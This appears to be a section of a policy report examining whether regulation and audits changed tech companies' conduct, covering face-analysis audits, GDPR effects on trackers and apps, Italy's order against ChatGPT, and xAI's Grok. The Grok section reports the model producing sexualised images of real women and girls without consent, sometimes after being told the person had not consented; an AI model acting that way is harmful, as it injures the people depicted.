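Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
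|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |

The timing suggests that the audit caused at least part of the improvement. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers contacted it, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The companies didn't have the test photographs, so they couldn't have trained their software on them.

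The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so a difference-in-differences estimate is impossible. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points in 2017, for example, Amazon would have improved by slightly more than IBM without being named. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because police forces used its product and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos had therefore been under some of the same pressure as the named companies, which would make the effect of naming look smaller than it was.

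Amazon's response supports the claim that naming companies works. According to *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, Amazon also released an updated product after researchers published its audit results. By then, Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. But the improvement seems to have been narrow, and *Saving Face* suggests that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what auditors test.

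Tests of other tasks support this concern. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, examined 189 algorithms, including software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company can also choose a flattering way to measure its own progress. In its own version of the audit, IBM counted only cases in which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The researchers measured 16.97%.

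In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, Amazon for at least a year. Those decisions cost the companies more than retraining a model would have. But they followed mass protests against racism in the United States, which explain the timing much better than an audit from two years earlier.

### Trackers and apps after the GDPR

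The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations collect and use personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018 for all the organisations it covered, so researchers could compare how thousands of firms behaved just before and after that date.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Many of these vendors collect data about visitors. According to the trade publication AdExchanger, the sample included the 2,000 most popular sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, along with leading sites elsewhere. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU.

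Few other events could explain why so many websites dropped vendors in the same week. Websites that faced larger potential penalties also dropped more vendors, as expected if they were acting out of fear of the law. This is much stronger evidence of a change in routine practice than any available for the Seoul commitments.

The fall was temporary, according to MediaPost, and total vendor use had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. The reduction persisted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have removed vendors as a precaution and restored them when few penalties followed. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

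The law also had an effect that its drafters presumably didn't want. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, according to the published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*. Economists usually measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that four vendors have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which gives $H = 0.30$. If every website drops the smallest vendor and keeps the others, the remaining shares become about 44%, 33% and 22%. Concentration, measured by $H$, rises by 19% to 0.36 even though use of vendors has fallen by 10%.

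Google benefited most clearly from this process. AdExchanger reports that Google Ad Manager won 98.9% of its head-to-head contests with rival products, and Google Analytics won 93.5%. Google and Facebook both gained market share but lost business in absolute terms, because websites were using fewer vendors overall.

Other economists found a more lasting change when they looked separately at cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. Websites kept using fewer third-party cookies, but also began using more of their own. Their total requests to third parties fell at first, then resumed growing much as before. The GDPR also affected websites and consumers not covered by it, so using them as a comparison group would understate its effect.

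The largest estimates are for mobile apps. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because the law applied to almost everyone selling in Europe, they had to rely mainly on changes over time. Google can also remove apps or tighten its own rules, so a store-wide change is harder to attribute to the GDPR than the sudden drop in website vendors.

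The apps that left the market were not necessarily a loss. Some may have made money by collecting data they had no good reason to hold, and others may have had hardly any users. But the fall in new apps probably included useful ones that were never released, and their developers can't complain to a regulator.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT has to process what people type to answer them, so OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. According to the legal publisher Otto Schmidt (2023), OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

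The two sides met by video on 5 April, and six days later the regulator set out nine conditions in Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven before the ban would end. The main demands and responses were:

| Demand | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it uses their data in training | 30 April | Published more information |
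| Let people object to the use of their data | 30 April | Opened a form for people in the EU |
| Stop citing a contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask Italian users their age | 30 April | Added an age check in Italy |
| Introduce a system to verify ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired a company, Yoti, to provide one |
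| Run an information campaign on terms agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a campaign without that agreement |

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, two days before the deadline, and the regulator accepted the changes, ANSA (2023) reported. The Garante's order very likely led OpenAI to add the age check, since OpenAI introduced it for sign-ups in Italy and so was probably not making a general change of company policy. It is somewhat less certain that the order led to the objection form, because OpenAI offered the form throughout the EU. Other European regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, and OpenAI may also have been trying to satisfy them.

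OpenAI complied more readily with the Garante's demands while ChatGPT was offline. It met the conditions for reopening within 17 days of the order, but was less careful about the information campaign, which came due after the service had resumed. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, writes that the regulator objected to the campaign's choice of media and very short duration, and rejected a revised proposal as inadequate. The Garante could have stopped the service again but didn't. A national campaign on radio and television is also more expensive than a web form, so the regulator's loss of leverage may not be the only reason for the difference.

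In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which was 1.58% of its 2023 turnover, or about six days' revenue. It also ordered a new six-month information campaign. It found, among other violations, that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training before ChatGPT's launch, and had no age checks. OpenAI challenged both penalties before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which annulled them on 18 March 2026.

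Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in an EU country answers to that country's authority for its cross-border activities. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine. PPC Land reports that, in the court's view, the Garante lost jurisdiction with that recognition, and that other European authorities had handed their files to Ireland. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questioned whether the fine was proportionate but found the underlying violations difficult to dispute.

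The annulment also cancelled the €15 million guarantee that OpenAI had to provide during the case. Italy therefore affected the company through the four-week loss of its service and the threat of later penalties. OpenAI had made most of the changes nearly three years before the annulment.

### Grok and the sexualised images of January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, an AI model from X's owner, xAI, to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

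| January 2026 | Action by governments | Change by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to report on its response | |
| 5 January | The UK regulator Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | | X restricts Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
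| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| 16 January | California orders xAI to stop producing such images | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

X's first change was weak because subscribers could still make the images, and people who didn't pay could use Grok's separate app and website. X tightened the restrictions five days later, after two countries had cut off access and Ofcom had opened its investigation.

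X also said it would prevent users from generating images of real people in such clothing where this was illegal. Because this restriction depends on local law, it is good evidence that the law influenced the company. The ban on editing photographs is harder to explain because it applied everywhere. Victims and journalists were condemning the company, and US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which could have harmed the company far more than a block in one country. So many demands came within two weeks that nobody outside the company can say how much each one contributed.

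The restrictions didn't fully work. Later in January, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, sometimes after they had told it that the person pictured had not consented. By then Grok's public account was posting far fewer such images, so X had limited what Grok posted publicly more than what it would produce in private.

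### Why outsiders could see these effects

Outsiders could measure the results often and without the companies' cooperation. Economists could count a website's vendors by visiting it, and reporters could ask Grok for an image. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether a company would stop a dangerous training run.

The large number of websites made the GDPR's effect easy to distinguish from chance, but a small sample can also be informative. The face-analysis audit covered only five companies, but each product had to classify more than a thousand photographs, and the researchers ran the same test again a year later. There are also about five frontier developers. Independent researchers could learn much more about how a promise or law affects these developers by running the same set of tests before and after it, and publishing each company's results by name.

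Effects were also easier to see when authorities could stop a service, because the company had to act quickly and its users would notice. The US government used the same power on a frontier model when it forced Claude Fable 5 offline. The evidence therefore differs partly because governments use different kinds of measures, regardless of whether the harm is present or catastrophic.

These cases do not show that present-harm regulation usually works, because they are among the best documented and attracted unusual attention. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000, according to PPC Land. Most of those cases will never have a before-and-after study.

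### Changed conduct and actual harm

A company can change its conduct without reducing the harm that prompted the complaint. More accurate face analysis is fairer to people the software used to misclassify, but it can also make surveillance more effective. IBM's attempt to fix its products created a new problem, because the company sought more varied training data by building a face-recognition dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

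The GDPR studies count vendors, cookies and apps, none of which directly measures an invasion of privacy. A website that removes five small trackers but keeps Google's may collect almost as much about its visitors as before. The increase in websites' own cookies suggests that websites took over some of the tracking that outside companies had done. The lasting fall in third-party cookies is still encouraging, because outside companies probably found it harder to follow people from one site to another. To show how much people benefited, researchers would need to connect these changes to harms such as identity theft or unfair prices.

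It is also unclear how much the action against ChatGPT benefited ordinary Italians. ThePrint reports that people who objected to the use of their data had to provide detailed personal information and evidence from relevant prompts, which may have discouraged many of them. OpenAI could meet the conditions for reopening without stopping ChatGPT from producing false statements, because the Garante had asked for correction or deletion on request. According to Chiara, the Garante considered ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people a continuing violation in February 2024, and passed that part of the case to Ireland.

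The link between conduct and harm is closest in the Grok case, because a sexualised picture of a real person, made without consent and posted publicly, is itself an injury. If Grok's account posts fewer such pictures, fewer people are injured there, but the total could stay high if users move to other tools. Italy's regulator has also ordered a temporary limit on data processing by Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images (Garante, 2026). The company behind Clothoff is based in the British Virgin Islands and probably has much less to lose in Italy than X does.
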